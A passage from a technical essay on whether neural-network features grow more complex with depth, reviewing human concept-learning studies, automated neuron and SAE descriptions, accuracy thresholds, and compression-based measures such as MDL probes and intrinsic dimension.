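The best reply to Goodman is that the choice of basic terms need not be arbitrary. Descriptions of features are for people, who find some concepts simpler than others, so we can choose a language that gives those concepts short descriptions. The language of semantic regexes is already partly based on human concepts, because its labels are English words and phrases.

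*Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) tested whether description length predicts how hard a concept is to learn. The concepts were rules about features that are either present or absent. Feldman measured a concept's length by counting how many times features appear in its shortest formula built from "and", "or" and "not". For example, "large and shaded, or large and unshaded" shortens to "large", so its length is 1. "Large and shaded, or small and unshaded" has no shorter equivalent, so its length is 4.

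The 215 participants learned to recognise invented species of amoeba, which differed in the number, size, shape and shading of their nuclei. For each species, they saw all the possible amoebas on one screen, divided into examples and non-examples, usually for 10 to 20 seconds. They then classified the amoebas one at a time. Feldman used 41 types of concept, most in two versions, one with the smaller group as the species and one with the larger. Accuracy fell as the formulas got longer, and participants did better when the species was the smaller group. Together, these factors explained half of the variance (R² = 0.50).

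Feldman's lengths also appeared to solve an old puzzle about why some concepts are harder than others. In 1961, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins studied the six types of concept that pick out four of the eight possible objects with three features. People found type I easiest, then type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and then type VI. The table shows Feldman's lengths and two alternatives, where a, b and c are the three features.

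| Type | Rule | Feldman's length | Corrected length | Length with "or else" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | a is absent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | a and b are both present or both absent | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| III | if c is present, b is absent; if c is absent, a is absent | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| IV | at most one feature is present | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| V | a is present exactly when b and c both are | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| VI | an even number of features is present | 10 | 10 | 3 |

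Feldman's lengths match the order of difficulty exactly, but some are not the shortest possible, because Feldman shortened the formulas with rules of thumb such as factoring, which give only an upper bound. *A note on the complexity of Boolean concepts* (Vigo, 2006) shows that a more thorough procedure gives shorter formulas for some of the six types, and that the new lengths no longer predict the order. *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning* (Vigo, 2009) reports that 9 of Feldman's 41 lengths were too high. With the corrected lengths in *The acquisition of Boolean concepts* (Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, 2013), type III is as short as type II, although people find it harder. Feature descriptions carry the same risk, since a pattern in their lengths may partly disappear when a more thorough search finds shorter descriptions.

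Goodwin and Johnson-Laird also see no good reason to exclude "or else". Allowing it gives the lengths in the last column, where type VI, the hardest for people, has a shorter description than types III and IV. They also note that the size of the species accounted for almost 20% of the variance in Feldman's data, which leaves roughly 30% for length. Their own theory counts the separate cases a person has to keep in mind and explains 57%. In an experiment they describe, participants learned which positions of three switches turned on a light. Only 2% of the participants' descriptions were the shortest possible in "and", "or" and "not". Many used other terms, for example that two switches were in the same position, or that the switches were all on or all off.

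The criticisms weaken Feldman's formula more than the idea of anchoring. They show that anchoring requires evidence about which terms are basic for people. To collect such evidence, Piantadosi and colleagues taught participants more than 100 concepts, including some that compare objects, such as "there is another object of the same shape". They tested which sets of basic terms best predicted participants' answers during learning. The best sets had more logical terms than necessary and included words like "every" and "some" applied to objects. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on symbols, lexemes, fields and contexts.

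### Simple for people and simple for a network

Even a perfectly anchored language would measure how complex a feature is for people, which may differ from how complex it is for a network. In the table, type II has a shorter formula than type IV, and people find it easier. But a single artificial neuron, which adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold, can compute type IV and not type II. It computes type IV by firing when fewer than two features are present. Type II needs at least two such neurons in sequence, because no weighted sum separates "both or neither" from "exactly one". Likewise, one neuron can compute a weighted vote among 200 words, but a person would need a very long list to describe it.

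Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, separate these two kinds of complexity. Representation complexity is how long a description of a model's parts and their connections must be. Once we fix a code, it depends only on the model. Interpretation complexity is how hard it is to match those parts to human concepts, and it varies with the interpreter's goals, background and abilities. (They note that the usual measures also assume unlimited computing power, unlike newer ones such as epiplexity.) The two complexities could still rise and fall together. Gauderis and colleagues discuss explanatory optimism, the conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable model because the regularities it exploits are often ones that people use too. They do not prove this conjecture, and their formal results do not depend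 on it.

Some experimental evidence supports a connection. In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024) taught language models an invented word, "bnik", from 20 labelled examples in the prompt. The word stood for a numerical concept, such as "less than 5", which takes one operator, or "between 5 and 10", which takes three. As the number of operators rose from one to five, accuracy fell from 83% to 66% for Gemma-2-9B and from 90% to 74% for Qwen2-72B, the largest of the four models. So concepts with longer descriptions in a human notation were also harder for the models. These lengths still depend on the notation, which allowed only nine fractions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts would have shorter descriptions if it allowed more.

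*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) reports a similar preference in GPT-4. The prompt's examples fitted both a rule that copies the first of several bits and a rule that takes a majority vote of three bits. GPT-4 applied the copying rule to new cases and used the majority rule only when the examples ruled out copying. A single neuron can compute either rule, so formula length predicted GPT-4's choice here better than neuron count would have. Both experiments tested what a whole model infers from examples, and neither measured the features in its layers.

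## When a description is accurate enough to be measured

Even in a fixed language, we can always shorten a description by accepting more errors. For example, the one-component description "on" could be used for any feature if we ignored accuracy. The first premise therefore requires descriptions to be equally adequate at every layer. An explainer usually writes one description per feature, which gives only one length and one accuracy. To compare features fairly, we need the best accuracy achievable for each feature at every length.

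### Accuracy at each length

Suppose we have found the best descriptions of two features at each length and scored them on the detection test.

| Components | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.86 | not tried |

If a description has to score 0.75 to be adequate, B is more complex than A because it needs two components and A needs one. The two tie at a threshold of 0.81, and at 0.85 A is more complex because it needs four components and B needs three.

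Real features could easily have curves like these. B could be the feature for the politician's surname after a title. A description with only the surname matches far too much text, and adding the title removes most of the errors. A could be a feature for days of the week that behaves differently in a few unusual settings. One field describes most of its activity, and each exception requires another component that adds only a little accuracy.

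Changing the threshold can also reverse a comparison between layers. If every feature in an early layer were like A and every feature in a late layer were like B, the average count would rise from 1 to 2 from the early layer to the late one at a threshold of 0.75, but fall from 4 to 3 at a threshold of 0.85.

Without a threshold, the measured complexity depends on when the explainer stops adding components. If it stopped when the next component would add less than 0.03, it would describe A with one component, at 0.78, and B with three, at 0.85. B would look three times as complex as A, even though A needs more components than B to reach 0.85.

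Such curves are hard to measure for a single feature. Boggust and colleagues scored each description on 100 excerpts, which at an accuracy of 0.8 gives a standard error of about 0.04. That is as large as the gap between A and B at three components, so only averages over many features are worth comparing. Some features will also fail to reach the threshold at any length we try. If we drop them, a layer full of hard features will look simple because only its easy features remain. We should report the share of features that fail alongside the average length.

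### Logical formulas for image neurons

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) drew an early version of this curve. They studied neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier, using pictures in which every region had labels such as "cat", "car" or "white". For each neuron, they marked the regions where it was most active, then searched for the logical formula, such as "(cat or car) and white", that best matched those regions.

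Overlap measures how well a formula matches a neuron. It is the area that both cover divided by the area that at least one covers. If a neuron is active on 100 pixels, a formula covers 80, and they share 60, the overlap is 60/120, or 0.5.

There are too many formulas to test, so Mu and Andreas used a beam search. At each length, they kept the ten best formulas and extended each by one concept. The average overlap rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten concepts, an increase of 68%.

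Overlap could not have fallen, because a search that allows ten concepts can still return a formula with one. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) point out in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* that overlap would approach 1 if formula length were unlimited. The size of the increase is more informative. Single-concept labels left out a good deal of what these neurons respond to, and even ten concepts left out most of it. But the curve is an average for one layer, so it doesn't show whether later layers need longer formulas.

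La Rosa and Gilpin also checked the beam search against an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best formula. The algorithm calculates the highest overlap that any extension of a partial formula could reach, and discards the formula if another one is certain to do better. With 1,198 concepts, many of them overlapping, this search took about 96 minutes per neuron, roughly as long as the basic beam search.

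Beam search had returned a different formula for 9% of the neurons in ResNet-18 and for 23% and 39% in two other image classifiers. The improvements were small. Among the affected ResNet-18 neurons, average overlap rose from 0.073 to 0.077. In one case, "(table or sink) and white" became "(white and table) or sink", which raised the overlap from 0.036 to 0.040 and left the number of concepts at three.

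However, most of the errors involved formulas with "and" or "and not", which describe neurons that respond to a concept only under certain conditions. If such neurons are more common in late layers, a weak search will describe those layers least accurately. The explainer for semantic regexes makes one attempt per feature, so it is probably a much weaker search than a beam search of width ten.

### Descriptions based on the strongest activity

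The weaker activity that descriptions tend to miss can account for most of a neuron's effect. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) switched off the neurons of the image classifier ResNet-50 one at a time and measured how the network's accuracy and error changed on 50,000 images. The 100 images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top tenth of images accounted for 31%. One neuron responds to snow and skiing when highly active and to dog-like animals when less active, so methods that look only at the top images miss its response to the animals.

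This gap also varies with depth. The top 100 images accounted for 0.3% of a neuron's effect in the first layer and 2.0% in the last block of layers, so a method that uses only the strongest inputs leaves out more in early layers. If the same held for semantic regexes, they would undercount more in early layers than in late ones, and the true rise with depth would be less steep than the measured one. It may not hold, because SAE features, unlike ResNet neurons, are inactive on most inputs.

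Covering a neuron's whole range of activity makes descriptions much longer. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, find a separate formula for each part of that range. Oikarinen and Weng count five ranges and 15 concepts per neuron, and consider the result rather hard to understand.

Their own method describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 1 × pet. To predict the neuron's activity on a new image, they multiply each weight by the probability that the image contains the concept and add the results. They allow up to ten concepts and stop when no further concept raises the correlation between predicted and real activity by at least 0.02. For ResNet-50, the averages were as follows.

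| Block of layers | Concepts per description | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 0.38 |

Descriptions are longest in the last block, which seems to agree with the result for semantic regexes, but they are also most accurate there. The search kept adding concepts in block 4 because they kept improving accuracy, and it stopped earlier in block 1.

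At equal accuracy, early neurons might even need longer descriptions than late ones. When Oikarinen and Weng took their concepts only from image labels, descriptions in block 1 used about two concepts and reached a correlation of 0.10. In block 4, an older method that gives each neuron a single concept reached 0.19. This is probably because image labels name objects, while early neurons respond to edges and textures. Oikarinen and Weng add that their test uses whole images, which puts neurons with location-specific activity at a disadvantage.

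Descriptions of vision transformer neurons averaged fewer than two concepts, and Oikarinen and Weng suggest that this is because most of the neurons either have one clear meaning or are very hard to interpret. The search stops early in both cases, because one concept is enough for the first kind of neuron and no concept helps with the second. A short description can therefore mean either that a neuron is very simple or that the method cannot describe it.

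### High scores and wrong descriptions

A score threshold is only useful if the test that produces the scores catches errors. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined 300 of OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons, all with scores of at least 0.8. A language model listed words and phrases that fitted each description and put them into sentences. The neurons fired on 64% of these. Huang and colleagues then collected text on which the neurons did fire, and only 50% of it fitted the descriptions. One neuron, described as firing on days of the week, fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

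OpenAI's score did not predict which of the 300 descriptions would do better (correlation −0.1). This is partly expected, since all 300 already had high scores. But Huang and colleagues also identify a flaw in the score, which was based on only ten excerpts, five with the strongest activity and five random ones.

Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is about 0.5%. The description will therefore almost always get a perfect score, even though the neuron doesn't fire on one of the two years it names.

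The correct description in this example is shorter than the wrong one. For the days-of-the-week neuron, an accurate description would be longer, because it would have to list particular days and include whatever made the neuron fire near Philadelphia. Inaccurate descriptions can be too long or too short, so we cannot correct for inaccuracy by adding a fixed number of components.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's behaviour as their descriptions suggest. In one type of task, the model completes "The year after 2023 is". They replaced the activity of neurons with the values they have when the year is 2000, and checked whether the model then answered 2001. On most tasks, neurons selected by their descriptions had no more effect than random ones. Neurons selected because their activity tracked the relevant tokens had a much larger effect, so the problem lay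 at least partly in the descriptions.

Including a feature's effects can also lengthen its description. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared two descriptions of each of 100 SAE features by hand, one based on what triggers the feature and one on the words it promotes. Some pairs matched, while others covered different aspects of the feature and gave a fuller description when combined. Component counts for semantic regexes cover only the triggers.

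Different tests detect different errors. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness tests that Boggust and colleagues later used. One of its examples is a feature for the expression "under someone's belt", described only as "belt". That description does well on responsiveness and purity, because the text that activates the feature contains the word "belt". It does badly on clarity, because new sentences about belts don't activate the feature.

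Choosing descriptions by a single score can make them worse on other measures. Puri and colleagues selected the 10% of neuron descriptions for Llama-3.1-8B that scored best on a test like OpenAI's. These descriptions had only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than average, and lower purity.

### Features with several meanings

Low purity often means that a feature responds to more than one thing. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) write several descriptions for each feature and score how different they are. One unit in GPT-2 XL responds to quantities, to personal experiences or opinions, and to indefinite articles such as "a". Joining these three descriptions with "or" gives a single description with at least three components.

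The detection test may not require a description to cover all three meanings. Suppose 80% of the excerpts that activate a feature involve its main meaning. A description of that meaning alone gets those excerpts right, and if it also gets all the random ones right, it scores 0.9. If the three meanings are equally common, the same kind of description scores only 0.67. At a threshold of 0.85, the first feature has a count of one and the second a count of three, although both have three meanings.

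The average number of meanings per neuron did not rise steadily with depth in any of the three models tested in *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026). *NeuronScope* used several language-model agents to split each neuron's description into single conditions and group these by meaning. In Llama-3.1-8B, neurons had an average of 5.1 meanings at layer 5, 5.5 at layer 10, 4.7 at layer 20 and 4.5 at layer 31. In Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, the averages stayed between 2.2 and 2.5.

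Golimblevskaia and colleagues did a similar count for transcoders, which resemble SAEs but reproduce what an MLP does to its input. For each feature, they grouped the excerpts that activate it by which earlier features and attention heads contributed to the activation. In Gemma-2-2B, features averaged 1.05 groups at layer 0, 4.5 at layer 7, 2.8 at layer 12 and 2.95 at layer 21. So extra meanings could lengthen descriptions between the first layer and the middle ones, but there is little sign they would do so from the middle to the end. Neither study used SAEs on the residual stream, where Boggust and colleagues found the rise.

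When an explainer can't find a pattern, it may write a longer description. One description in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* lists prepositions, function words, nouns and "other parts of speech", then adds that they provide context or serve as linkers, often in idiomatic expressions. It scored 0.53 on a fuzzing test, close to guessing. Semantic regexes have the same problem. For one badly mixed feature, the explainer wrote a context of "syntax" and a long alternation that included "by", "last", "then", an opening bracket and an arrow. Boggust and colleagues print a shortened form, which still has six components, twice as many as "born" followed by a location and a date.

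### Accuracy by layer

If accuracy fell steadily with depth, we would at least know that the deepest layers had the least reliable counts. Boggust and colleagues pool their accuracy scores across all layers, but three other studies report scores for individual layers.

| Study | Units | Test | Layers | Scores, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puri and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B neurons | clarity | 3, 12, 20, 25 | 0.60, 0.44, 0.67, 0.59 |
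| Golimblevskaia and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B transcoder features | clarity | 0, 7, 12, 21 | 0.51, 0.44, 0.15, 0.36 |
| Golimblevskaia and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B transcoder features | responsiveness | 0, 7, 12, 21 | 0.23, 0.17, 0.10, 0.71 |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B neurons | correlation | 5, 9, 18, 25 | 0.66, 0.62, 0.62, 0.55 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B neurons | correlation | 5, 10, 20, 31 | 0.51, 0.39, 0.52, 0.41 |
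| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B neurons | correlation | 5, 9, 18, 25 | 0.59, 0.57, 0.56, 0.57 |

Scores do not generally fall with depth. Only the Gemma neurons in Liu and colleagues' study come close to that pattern. In the other two studies of Gemma, scores are lowest at layer 12. Puri and colleagues inspected 50 features from that layer and found that they had many meanings. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that most features there depend heavily on context and respond to very specific patterns.

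Some of the differences between layers come from the tools. Puri and colleagues tuned their prompts on layer 20, and that layer then scored best. The transcoders for layers 0 and 7 have 70 or more features active at once, compared with 6 at layer 12 and 13 at layer 21, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute the poor descriptions at layers 0 and 7 to this. The results also depend on the test, since clarity falls by almost a third from layer 0 to layer 21 while responsiveness triples.

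Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that existing descriptions were worse for context-dependent features than for other features, which suggests that the component count understates complexity. If the explainer leaves out the context, the count is too low for the features that should have the highest counts. In Gemma, this would affect the middle layers most, so the true curve might rise faster at first than the measured one and then level off or fall.

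There is also some evidence that first-attempt descriptions leave more room for improvement in later layers. Liu and colleagues revised each description over several rounds, using the neuron's real activity as feedback. In Gemma this raised the score by 0.06 at layer 5 and by 0.10 at layers 18 and 25. In the other two models the gain was about the same at every depth. Liu and colleagues don't report whether the revised descriptions were longer, so we don't know whether the first attempts had left out conditions or included wrong ones. Omitted conditions would make the measured rise in component count too small, while padding in the descriptions of hard cases would make it too large. The published results don't show which effect is stronger.

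A researcher could test this directly by prompting the explainer for the best description of each feature with one, two, three and four components. They would score the descriptions on text that includes near misses and plot the average accuracy at each length for every layer. If late layers had lower accuracy than early ones at every length, their features would be more complex on average whatever the threshold. If the curves crossed, the ranking of layers would depend on the threshold, as it does for A and B. Boggust and colleagues paid about 0.02 cents per description, so writing four for each of 12,000 GPT-2 features would cost about 10 dollars, plus the cost of scoring.

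## What compression-based methods measure at each layer

We need an accuracy threshold because description length and accuracy come in different units. The minimum description length (MDL) principle puts both into bits, so we can add them. Under this principle, the best model M of some data D is the one with the smallest total

L(M) + L(D given M)

L(M) is the number of bits it takes to write down the model. L(D given M) is the number of bits it takes to write down the data for someone who already has the model. Errors raise L(D given M), because we have to spell out whatever the model gets wrong.

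A feature's description can serve as the model and a record of where the feature fires as the data. Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 10,000 tokens, and nearly all of those 100 are surnames that follow a title. The table compares three ways of recording where it fires. As before, a description takes 2 bits per component plus 15.6 bits per word of the label. An outcome with probability p takes −log₂ p bits.

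| Description | Tokens it matches | Firing tokens among them | L(M) | L(D given M) | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | | 0 | 808 | 808 |
| a surname | 400 | 95 | 18 | 378 | 396 |
| a title, then a surname | 110 | 95 | 35 | 125 | 160 |

The second component adds 17 bits to the description but saves 253, so the two-component description is shorter overall, and we don't need a threshold to choose it. But the choice depends on the size of the dataset we use, because the saving grows with the amount of text. On 500 tokens with the same proportions, the second component would save only about 13 bits, and the one-component description would be shorter.

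Boggust and colleagues did not choose their descriptions this way. Other researchers have applied MDL and related ideas to neural networks, and the trend they find across layers depends on what they compress.

### Labels, given a layer's activations

Researchers usually score a probe by its accuracy, but Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, score it in bits. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who both have a layer's activations for a set of words. Only Alice has the labels, such as each word's part of speech, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good probe makes the labels more predictable, so Alice needs fewer bits to send them. Bob needs the probe too, so the score must also include the bits needed to communicate it.

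The online code includes this cost without sending the probe's weights:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe, its starting weights and a training procedure.
2. Alice sends the first block of labels at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels.
3. Both train the same probe on that block.
4. Alice encodes the next block using the probe's predictions, at −log₂ p bits for a label to which the probe gave probability p.
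5. Both retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far, and they repeat the last two steps until Bob has everything.

If t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probe after i blocks, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

When a probe learns slowly, the early blocks take many bits to send. Suppose Alice sends 1,024 yes-or-no labels in four blocks. Without a probe, the labels would take 1,024 bits.

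| Labels in block | Bits per label, layer A | Bits, layer A | Bits per label, layer B | Bits, layer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 128 | 1 | 128 |
| 128 | 0.8 | 102.4 | 0.4 | 51.2 |
| 256 | 0.5 | 128 | 0.2 | 51.2 |
| 512 | 0.25 | 128 | 0.1 | 51.2 |
| **Total** | | **486.4** | | **281.6** |

Encoding the labels takes about 486 bits at layer A and 282 at layer B. If layer B is the later one, the property has become easier to read with depth. Feature descriptions could still be longer at layer B. Suppose each label records whether a word is a politician's surname. If layer B has a feature that fires on exactly those words, a probe needs only a few examples to find it, so the labels take few bits to encode. But that feature's description has two components, which raises the average component count. We should therefore expect the labels for some properties to take fewer bits in the same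 layers where feature descriptions get longer.

Voita and Titov tested ELMo, a 2018 language model with a layer of word embeddings (layer 0) and two recurrent layers above it. They compared real part-of-speech tags with a control task, in which each word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. Encoding the real tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Real tags, accuracy | Real tags, kilobits | Random tags, accuracy | Random tags, kilobits |
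|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 173 | 96.3% | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 96 | 91.9% | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 115 | 89.4% | 717 |

The real tags take far fewer bits to encode at layer 1 than at layer 0, then slightly more after that. The random tags take more bits at every step, because a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag, and words are harder to identify from later layers. The method cannot give a single figure for how complex a layer is, because the trend depends on which property is probed.

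The table also shows why code length is more informative than accuracy. At layer 0, the probe predicts random tags more accurately than real ones, but needs far more data to do so. The accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 also changes with the random seed, while the gap in code length stays clear.

In a second experiment, Voita and Titov used seven kinds of label, including phrase types, semantic roles and coreference. From layer 0 to layer 1, the description length fell for all seven, by between 15% and 58%. From layer 1 to layer 2, it rose for five and fell very slightly for named entities and for relations between words. Some of the first drop occurs even without training. With random weights in the upper two layers, the description length of part-of-speech labels still fell from 462 kilobits at layer 0 to 294 at layer 1, then stayed at 294. In the trained model, it was 192 kilobits at layer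 1.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which uses MDL probes, describes the online code as one of two standard methods. The other, the variational code, directly measures the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. It treats each weight as a range of plausible values, and a weight needs few bits if its exact value hardly matters. Voita and Titov found the same pattern with both codes. The variational code also removes neurons that take more bits to describe than they save. At layer 1, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 neurons in its two hidden layers, which started with 1,000 each. The probe for random tags kept 272 and 260.

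### How the number of labels changes the ranking

In the surname example, the best description depended on the amount of text. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) argues that MDL probes have the same weakness. In its example, one set of activations contains a copy of the correct label that is sometimes wrong, and another contains raw data from which a probe can work out every label exactly, but only after seeing many examples. The noisy copy gives the shorter code when there are few labels, but the raw data does when there are many.

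They found such a reversal in ELMo, again with part-of-speech tags. Their figures are in nats, a unit of about 1.44 bits.

| Measure | Labels | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDL | 461 | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| MDL | 474,838 | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
| Surplus description length | 474,838 | over 40,883 | 2,765 | 7,070 |

With 461 labels, layer 0 looks best and description length rises with depth, but with 474,838 labels, layer 0 is by far the worst. A researcher with only the small dataset would therefore have reported the opposite trend between the first two layers.

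The last row shows the measure that Whitney and colleagues propose instead. We first choose an acceptable error ε, in nats or bits per label. Surplus description length adds up only the cost above ε:

surplus = Σ max(0, Lᵢ − ε)

Here Lᵢ is the expected number of bits needed to encode a new label after training on i labels. Once the probe reaches ε, further labels add nothing to the surplus. In the example with 1,024 labels and ε = 0.25 bits, the surplus is about 230 bits for layer A and 115 for layer B. Another million labels would leave both surpluses unchanged as long as the probe does not get worse, but the MDL totals would keep growing.

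The surplus also separates layers 1 and 2 of ELMo more clearly than MDL does. Layer 2's surplus is 2.6 times layer 1's, while its MDL is 24% higher. The difference in MDL is smaller because MDL also counts the unpredictability that remains in every label after training, which is large in total and similar at both layers. With only 461 labels, no layer reached the chosen error of 0.1, so the method gave lower bounds and could not rank the layers.

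The choice of ε still matters, just as the accuracy threshold did for descriptions. If ε is loose, the noisy copy of the label scores better because a probe can use it immediately. If ε is strict, a probe that has only the noisy copy never reaches ε. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes subtracting the error that the trained probe achieves on new data. This avoids the original ε-free version's need for unlimited data and knowledge of the best possible error, but it compares layers at different levels of accuracy. If the final errors in the example are 0.25 bits for layer A and 0.1 bits for layer B, the excess is 230 bits for A and 179 bits for B, a smaller gap than with a common ε.

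### The activations themselves

A second group of methods leaves out labels and measures the activations. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code for sending activations. The sender transmits the decoder once, then a list of active features for each token. With a large dataset, the lists account for nearly all the bits. If L₀ features are active on a token, the dictionary has D features and each activity takes B bits, the cost per token is at most about

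L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

The log₂ D bits identify which feature is active. An SAE on layer 8 of GPT-2 with 65 active features, a dictionary of 25,000 features and 7 bits per activity uses 1,405 bits per token and explains 93% of the variance. Sending the layer's 768 raw numbers at the same precision takes 5,376 bits but loses nothing.

At the other extreme, an SAE could have a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one feature is active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate a description length of 13,993 bits for this SAE, but they seem to have multiplied B by log₂ D instead of adding them. Their formula gives about 2,006 bits. This is still more than 1,405, even without counting the decoder, which would be impossibly large. Their conclusion that the sparsest SAE does not have the shortest code therefore holds.

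One experiment compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that reproduced images of handwritten digits equally well. Very sparse SAEs learned features resembling whole digits, and dense ones learned small dots. The SAE with the shortest description length was between these in sparsity and learned pen strokes, which many digits share.

Their method is also relevant to counting components, because SAEs often split one feature into several. Suppose two properties are each present on 10% of tokens. An SAE could represent them with two features, one for each property, or with three, for the first property alone, the second alone and both together. Three features are always sparser, since one feature fires instead of two when both properties are present. Which option has the shorter description length depends on how often the properties occur together. If they are independent, two features take 0.94 bits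 per token and three take 0.95. If 90% of the tokens with one property also have the other, two features still take 0.94 bits but three take only 0.60.

A standard SAE penalizes activity, so it can split features that MDL would keep whole. Bricken and colleagues found dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts. A semantic regex for each of these would need a context as well as a symbol, so splitting replaces a single one-component description with dozens of two-component descriptions. If SAEs split more features in late layers, the component count would rise for that reason alone. Ayonrinde and colleagues did not compare layers, but their formula makes it easy to do so. When all layers have dictionaries of the same size and equally accurate reconstructions, the bound depends only on how many features are active.

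Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, do compare layers, using the number of effective features. They run text through the model and compute each SAE feature's share pᵢ of all the feature activity in a layer. The number of effective features is then

F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

F is 4 when four features have equal shares of the activity, but about 2.6 when one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, so rare and weak features count for less. In very small networks that passed 20 known features through five neurons, this measure agreed closely with a reference value from the networks' weights (correlation 0.94).

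In Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model, F grows in the early layers, shrinks in the middle, grows again and falls at the end. It peaks in an early MLP, but its exact value there is uncertain because Bereska and colleagues report both 5,600 and 10,000 effective features. They call the result exploratory. F also depends on the SAE's settings. If the penalty on activity is too weak, F keeps growing as the dictionary gets larger, so comparisons between layers require the same settings at every layer.

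F does not depend on how complicated each feature is. A layer with thousands of features that each fire on a single word could have a very high F, even though each feature's description has only one component. Another layer could have few effective features, each with a long description.

### The shape of the cloud of activations

We can measure intrinsic dimension without an SAE. If we plot a layer's activations for many texts as points, they lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the full activation space. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates we need to locate a point on that surface. It is related to code length because doubling the precision of a point's location takes about one more bit per intrinsic dimension.

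TwoNN, a common estimator of intrinsic dimension, compares each point's distance to its nearest neighbour, r₁, with its distance to the second nearest, r₂. When the dimension is high, these distances are nearly equal. If the points are spread evenly at the scale of these distances, the average of ln(r₂/r₁) is 1/d, where d is the dimension, so an average of 0.05 implies 20 dimensions.

In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used TwoNN to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the residual streams of six language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. On ordinary text, intrinsic dimension peaks in intermediate layers, roughly where probes do best on tests of syntax and meaning.

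They then used pairs of sentence types that differ in difficulty but hardly at all in vocabulary:

- Clauses nested with "that" had a higher intrinsic dimension than clauses joined with "and". The gap typically opened in the layers of the peak or just before them, and considerably earlier in only one model. It then lasted through the remaining layers.
- "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" is harder for people than "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting". Sentences of the harder type had a higher dimension only up to about the peak. After that the difference disappeared, and in four of the six models it reversed.
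- Ambiguous sentences, in which a clause could describe either of two people, tended to have a slightly higher dimension than unambiguous ones, without a clear change at the peak.

The reversal may come from measuring only the last token, which lies inside the nested clause in the easier sentences but outside it in the harder ones. In any case, intrinsic dimension depends on the text as well as the layer, and it grows with the length of the input, so comparisons between layers must use the same sentences.

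These results suggest that complex syntax affects the activations. But they give little support to a steady rise in feature complexity with depth, since the activations' dimension on ordinary text falls after the middle layers. Features in late layers could still have long descriptions, because a feature may fire only when several conditions hold, even while the activations as a whole vary along fewer dimensions.

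### The mechanism inside the weights

Neither labels nor activations show how much machinery a network uses to compute something. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, try to find a short description of that machinery by dividing up the weights. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, treats all the network's weights as one long vector θ and writes it as a sum of parts:

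θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

Each part is as long as θ, though most of its entries can be zero, and it can include weights from several layers. Training aims for three properties:

- Faithfulness: the parts add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: on any given input, a few parts are enough to reproduce the network's output.
- Simplicity: each part uses as little machinery as possible.

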